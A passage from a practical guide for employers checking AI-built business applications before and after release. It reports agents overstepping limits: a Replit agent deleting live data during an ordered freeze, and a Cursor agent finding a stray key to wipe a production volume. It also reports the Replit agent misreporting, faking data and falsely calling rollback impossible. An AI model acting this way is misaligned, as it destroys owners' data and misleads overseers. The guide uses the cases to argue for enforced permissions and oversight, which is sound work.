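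The firm's old invoices are a good source of test cases because the finance department has already settled what they should contain. The assistant should pick the awkward ones, with part hours, credits, discounts or month-end dates. A random sample also helps, but even if 30 invoices all match, the error rate could still be about one in ten, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb.

### Experiments on helping people test

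Researchers have tried to make testing easier for spreadsheet users, who rarely plan their tests. The best-developed method is "What You See Is What You Test". Each formula cell has a small box that the user ticks when she judges the value correct. Cell borders range from red for untested to blue for tested, with shades in between. A bar shows how much of the whole spreadsheet she has tested.

The software tracks every link through which one cell's value feeds into another, and colours the borders according to which links she has tested. A link counts as tested only when she has approved a value that used it. For example, an invoice formula might apply one hourly rate on weekdays and another at weekends. If she approves only a weekday invoice, the weekend rate remains untested and the border stays partly red. A feature called "Help Me Test" then suggests input values that would use the remaining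 links.

In an experiment published in 2000, people using the method tested significantly more effectively and efficiently than people without it, although nobody had taught them the theory behind it. In a 2002 study listed in Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, two groups used the method to debug spreadsheets. One group also had assertions about the cells' values, which the researchers had written in advance, and was significantly better at fixing the errors.

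The assertions are the easiest part for an approver to copy. The assistant could tell the agent that no repair invoice may be negative and that any above €5,000 needs a person's approval. In the 2002 study, though, computer scientists supplied the assertions, and a builder's own assertions will be less complete.

The colours can't correct a mistaken tick. At the rates of misjudgment in the spreadsheet studies, 40 judgments would include between two and nine mistakes. The gains may also be smaller for a portal that keeps its calculations on the server, because the experiments used spreadsheets, where the formula is beside its result. The tester can still record what nobody has tried yet by colouring each cell of the roles table once she has tested it, and doing the same with a list of invoice types.

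### When to pay for an attack

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an application. The portal should have one before its first real customers log in. The internal dashboard does not usually need one if it passes the signed-out test. The payment script has no web page to attack, so the money is better spent on its other controls.

Doing the two-account test first leaves a professional more time for what the assistant can't try, such as combining small weaknesses, uploading harmful files or abusing the password reset. The professional should still get the roles table and an account for every role. NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) explains that testers often focus on technical flaws such as injection and overlook broken access control and flaws in business rules, because finding these takes manual effort. A clean report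 from someone who had only one hotel's login is therefore weak evidence that the hotels can't see each other's requests.

AI agents can now carry out such attacks too. Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a "Level 3" test, separate from its scan of the source code, that examines the running application through a browser and the network. Lovable customers can connect a service from the security company Aikido, whose agents attack the application for several hours. Lovable says the service reports a problem only after confirming it with a real attack. This should keep false alarms rare, but it doesn't show how many faults the agents miss.

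There is still little independent evidence on AI testers. The consultancy Doyensec compared those from Aikido and its competitor XBOW on two real open-source web applications, and both found real vulnerabilities, according to a summary by PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers. Aikido paid for the study, though Doyensec says the company had no part in collecting or presenting the results. Two applications are too few to establish a detection rate that an approver could apply to the portal.

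In that comparison, logins and multiple user accounts complicated the work, and the agents changed or deleted test accounts and generated thousands of e-mails. An AI tester should therefore work only on the test copy, with invented customers, outgoing e-mail switched off and no keys to live systems. The employer also needs the hosting platform's permission for the attack and someone who can stop it.

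Used this way, an AI test is reasonable for a middle-tier application with a login and some personal data, or between professional tests of the portal. For health records, payments or anything else where one missed fault could do lasting harm, the employer should still hire a person to do the test. Lovable's *Security view* recommends an additional professional review for applications with sensitive data, and warns that "No issues found" means only that the last scan didn't find any.

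## Releasing, changing and retiring an application

Once the scans, code reading and tests are done, the owner (here the head of the repair department) has to decide whether real customers may log in to the portal. She can do this without reading code if she sees evidence that each of a few conditions holds, not just the builder's or the AI's word.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every serious finding is closed, or a named person has accepted it | A repeat test for each repair; a reason and an end date for each accepted risk |
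| Test and live data are separate | A request that a tester submits in the live portal appears in the live database and not in the test one |
| People, programs and the AI can reach only what they need | A list of all accounts and keys, with what each can change or delete |
| Backups work | The date on which somebody restored one to an empty copy and opened records from it |
| Logging is on | The log entries from a test that somebody ran that day |
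| Somebody can switch the portal off | Two people have done it as a trial |

The decision to leave a finding unfixed should be made by a person who would have to explain any resulting failure to the customers, not by the assistant. A known security hole in a package that the portal barely uses might be acceptable until the next update, but a fault that lets one hotel read another's requests is not.

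A backup can be useless if it includes the database but leaves out the photographs, or if it is stored in the same place as the original. Restoring one also shows how much work a failure would erase. If the portal makes a copy every night and receives 40 requests a day, a failure late in the evening, before the next backup, loses about 40 requests.

Switching off the payment script means cancelling its key at the bank, because anybody could restart a script that had only been stopped. When all six conditions hold, the owner can let in two or three hotels before the rest, so that a missing permission rule would expose only a few customers, who know they are in a trial.

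### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. In July 2025 he spent about nine days building an application on Replit without a developer. Its database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The coding agent could change the database directly because Replit then used one database for both building and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. SaaStr has published its own account of what followed.

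A user had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and repeated the instruction to an AI agent eleven times in capital letters. After some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the live data.

The agent's reports were also wrong. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had already complained of fake data and fake reports that covered up faults. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation for beginners already described rollbacks as including database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks.

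Fortune (2025) quotes another of the agent's messages, which called the deletion a catastrophic failure that had destroyed "months of work in seconds", although the application was nine days old. An AI model writes a confession like this when asked for one, so the confession is poor evidence of what happened or why. The command log is better evidence, and the platform's support staff are a better source on what can still be recovered.

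Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began separating test and live databases automatically, improved its rollbacks, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a planning mode in which users can work with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze, because the agent can still change code in its normal mode.

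On Replit, the AI agent can no longer change live records, but publishing an update still can. Replit warns that if a builder renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when the publishing page asks, the data in that column is lost. An office assistant who has the agent rename "Phone" to "Mobile number" and then clicks through the questions without reading them could delete every customer's number. Someone else should read the list of database changes before the builder approves it.

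Builders can also undo the separation between the test and live databases. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who found having two databases annoying asked how to go back to one, and another suggested connecting the live application to the test database. The approver should therefore repeat the separation test from time to time.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

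A similar deletion in April 2026 did more damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how the agent met a login problem during a routine task on the test system and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume, the disk space that holds a database. The agent searched for a key that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took nine seconds.

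Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete databases. The hosting company, Railway, stored its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data they were meant to protect, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental customers arrived at counters where staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

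Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own account, written by Abdelwahab. Railway keeps disaster backups in another location, but Crane could not have known they would help him. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible.

Crane wrote that Railway's keys could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, wrote that narrower keys existed, some limited to a single project and environment, but conceded that the easiest route produced a key with access to the whole account. Either way, an approver should ask what each key can delete, not what somebody created it for.

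Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion made by a program took effect immediately. Another customer had run into this eleven days before the PocketOS case, and a Railway employee explained the difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions made by programs.

Newer models have not ended such accidents. Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Nobody knows how many agents worked on live systems without incident, so the count doesn't give an accident rate.

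Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents written rules against destructive changes. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and the two cases support him. The rules are still worth writing, but the limits have to be set through permissions. An agent that works on the portal should have no key that can change live data. An agent running on someone's own computer may be able to use any key stored there, so the employer should also look for old keys in files unrelated to the portal.

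### What a wrong release setting can expose

Access limits would not have prevented Anthropic from publishing Claude Code's source code in March 2026. As Xie explains, no line of application code was wrong. Before release, a build tool packs a program's files into a compact form that is hard to read. It can also produce a source map, a file that links the packed version back to the original so that programmers can trace faults. Version 2.1.88 included a 59.8-megabyte source map containing the full original code.

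According to Trend Micro, the build tool made source maps by default, and the list of files to leave out of the package did not cover them, so the package included them. Either setting would have been harmless without the other. Testing the program would not have revealed the problem, because the program worked.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic called the exposure of Claude Code's source code "human error, not a security breach" and said it involved no customer data or credentials. The company withdrew the affected version, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people had copied the code to several public projects within hours.

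NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that Anthropic had fixed a similar exposure in 2025, but it returned in version 2.1.88. Five days before the March leak, a wrong setting in the company's publishing system had exposed about 3,000 unpublished files, according to BeyondMachines. If a leading AI laboratory can accidentally expose files twice in a week, an approver shouldn't expect a sales assistant to avoid it by being careful.

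Xie argues that AI tools are good at adding things and rarely check that something is absent. They write a list of excluded files when asked but don't update it when the project gains a new type of file, so a correct list goes out of date.

The check has to examine what the public receives. Before each release of the portal, somebody can ask an agent in a new session to list every file and address that a signed-out visitor can open, then compare the list with the one from the previous release. Any new entry needs an explanation. For example, a customer spreadsheet that the assistant uploaded to test an import function would appear in the new list.

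### Why an approval covers only one version

Suppose the portal passes every test, and a month later a hotel asks for its repair requests as a spreadsheet. The assistant passes this on to the agent, which writes an export function. Because the function needs several tables, the agent gives it the secret key, which bypasses the row-level security rules. The agent doesn't filter the export by company. All the pages the tester approved still work correctly, but any customer who clicks "Export" gets every customer's requests.

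The agent works from the files and the conversation, which usually don't include the approver's reasons. Deng and colleagues trace some of the vulnerabilities in their audit to memory failures of this kind, such as protecting new functions but leaving older ones open. Repairs can also create vulnerabilities, since the agent can respond to a customer's complaint by loosening a rule.

Small risks add up over many requests, as they do over the formulas in a spreadsheet. Nobody has measured how often an ordinary request breaks an approved protection. If 1% of requests did, the chance of at least one break in 50 requests would be about 39%. If 2% did, it would be about 64%. An assistant who makes several changes a week reaches 50 requests within months.

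The approver should approve a particular version and record its number or date. Someone other than the builder should have the right to publish. On Lovable, accepting a draft already changes the structure of the live database, so approval has to come before the draft is accepted. The roles table and any automatic tests based on it should stay where the agent can't edit them, because an agent that can change a test can make it pass without repairing the fault.

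A full review of every change would cost more than most employers will pay, and builders would start to avoid reviews. How much of the review to repeat can depend on the type of change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Text, colours, layout | Automatic scan and the two-account test |
| Login, roles, sharing, or who can open the portal | The whole roles table, and a professional's reading of the permission code |
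| A new table, a new kind of data or a new file type | Database rules, the list of public files, and the tier |
| A new connection to another system, or a new key | What the key can change and delete, and the tier |
| Prices, tax or other calculations | Awkward old invoices and the reconciliation checks |
| Repair of a security fault | The whole roles table, including functions that the repair should not have touched |
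| Change of platform, or of its database or login | All six release conditions |
| New users, or a new decision that relies on the figures | The tier, then whatever the new tier needs |

The situation in the last row can arise without a change in the code, so no tool will detect it. The owner has to ask about it at each regular review. An update to the AI model doesn't alter the published portal either, but the next request may produce different results. Fay Sears, an information security manager quoted in SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real*, makes this point in arguing for continuous review. After a model change, it is reasonable to treat the next request as if it touched permissions.

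In an emergency, a repair may have to go live before the review. The owner can allow this if she sets a date for the review, preferably the next working day.

### What to watch after release

Error messages and refused logins reveal little about a missing permission rule. When nothing stops the South's employee from reading the North's requests, the server logs her access as normal and successful. The log has to show which account opened which record and when, so that somebody can see that one account has opened hundreds of other companies' records. It should leave out passwords and the contents of requests, which would make the log worth stealing.

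The number of requests an account opens is the easiest sign of data theft to monitor. If a hotel employee normally opens about five requests a day, an alert at 50 will rarely go off during normal use. A hard limit of 50 a day would also slow a thief, who would need 80 days to read all 4,000 requests in the portal with one account. But the server and the database both have to enforce the limit, and it does nothing against a thief who can create new accounts.

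The owner should also have a daily count of the records in each table, which would show a deletion like Lemkin's by the next morning. New administrators and unusual numbers of outgoing e-mails should trigger an alert. A dependency check should run every week even if nobody has changed the portal, because people keep discovering security holes in packages that seemed safe at release.

The portal needs a named person and a deputy to receive alerts during working hours, and an agreement about who may switch it off outside those hours.

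### The first steps after a suspected exposure

If a hotel manager reports that he can see another hotel's prices, the order of the next steps matters, because a quick fix can destroy the evidence of who saw what.

1. Write down the time and exactly what he saw, and ask him for a screenshot.
2. Close the portal to visitors and stop any coding agent working on it. Delete nothing. Abdelwahab warns that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and can make it worse.
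3. Save copies of the logs, the database and the published version.
4. Replace any key that strangers could have seen.
5. Work out from the logs whose records strangers could open, since when, and whether anybody did. If the logs can't answer this, assume that somebody opened everything the fault left open.
6. Tell the person responsible for data protection on the same day. The GDPR generally allows 72 hours from discovery to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
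7. Repair the fault on the test copy, repeat the whole roles table, and reopen only when the release conditions hold again.

Closing the portal because of a false alarm means handling requests by e-mail for a few hours. Waiting for certainty can do much more harm, as shown by how quickly people copied Claude Code.

Lost data needs a different response, and there may be a deadline: Replit can recover a database for seven days after its removal, and Railway for 48 hours. Somebody should contact the platform's support staff at once rather than rely on the agent's opinion. Whoever restores the data should do so in a separate copy first, because rolling back the live portal would also discard every request customers had submitted since the saved state and could undo a security fix made since then.

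### When the builder leaves or the platform changes

An orphaned application is one that people still use but nobody can maintain. If the assistant leaves, the portal will probably keep running for a while. Problems start when the payment card in her name expires, or when a customer reports a fault and nobody can log in to the platform. If she built the portal in a personal account, she may still have access to the firm's customer data.

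Her unwritten knowledge leaves too, as it did with the staff who knew the correction for the Hobart Cup spreadsheet. A coding agent can explain to her successor what the portal's code does, which is an advantage over an old spreadsheet full of macros, but not what the code was meant to do. If only one employee of a hotel can see prices, the code doesn't show whether the hotel asked for that or the agent made a mistake.

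Changes to a platform can break an application even if its builder hasn't left. Until recently, copying an older Replit application could leave the copy and the original connected to the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, and its documentation explains what to do if a published application stopped working or lost its data connection. Replit is also moving older test databases to its own system. The move is automatic, but code that contains the old database address needs an update, and the passwords of custom database roles don't carry over. These fixes are small for someone who understands the instructions, but a department can't make them if it has forgotten that it has the application.

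Costs are also hard to predict. Lemkin paid $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days of building, and estimated that he would reach $8,000 a month. Most of these charges stop when the building stops, but an orphaned application that needs major repairs may cost far more than its subscription price.

The cheapest protection is a handover while the builder is still at the firm. The firm should own the platform account, the web address and the keys. The successor then makes a small change on the test copy, publishes it with approval and restores a backup without the builder's help. Anything he has to ask the builder should be added to the written notes.

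### Adopting, rebuilding or switching off

If the assistant has already left, the owner has three choices. One is to adopt the portal, which means finding a new person to maintain it and requiring it to meet the same release conditions as a new application. This suits an application that people depend on and whose code a professional finds tolerable.

Rebuilding is more realistic than it used to be, since AI can produce a new version in days. But the new version will have faults of its own, and checking it takes as much work as before. The choice depends mostly on whether the firm still has the list of rules. If it does, a rebuild on a good template may be less work than understanding somebody else's patched code. Otherwise, the old portal is the only record of what customers were allowed to do, so somebody should reconstruct the rules from it and confirm them with the repair staff and customers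 before replacing it. For invoices, the firm can run both versions on the same month's repairs and explain every difference.

Switching off an application is right when few people use it, or when it is dangerous and nobody is willing to maintain it. The usage log helps to settle arguments about whether to switch one off. An owner who isn't sure can close the application for two weeks, keep the data and see who complains, but this won't reveal a need that arises only at the end of the year.

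To shut down the portal properly, the owner tells users the closing date and gives them another way to send their requests. She exports the records that the law requires the firm to keep, such as invoices, in a format that opens without the portal, and has somebody open them to check. Then she has the remaining personal data deleted, including the copies in test databases and old backups, and cancels every key. She should end the subscription only after that, because ending it may cut off access to data that nobody has exported. The firm should keep paying for the web address for a few years, because anybody else who registered it could put up a copy of the login page and collect the passwords of customers who still have the old link.
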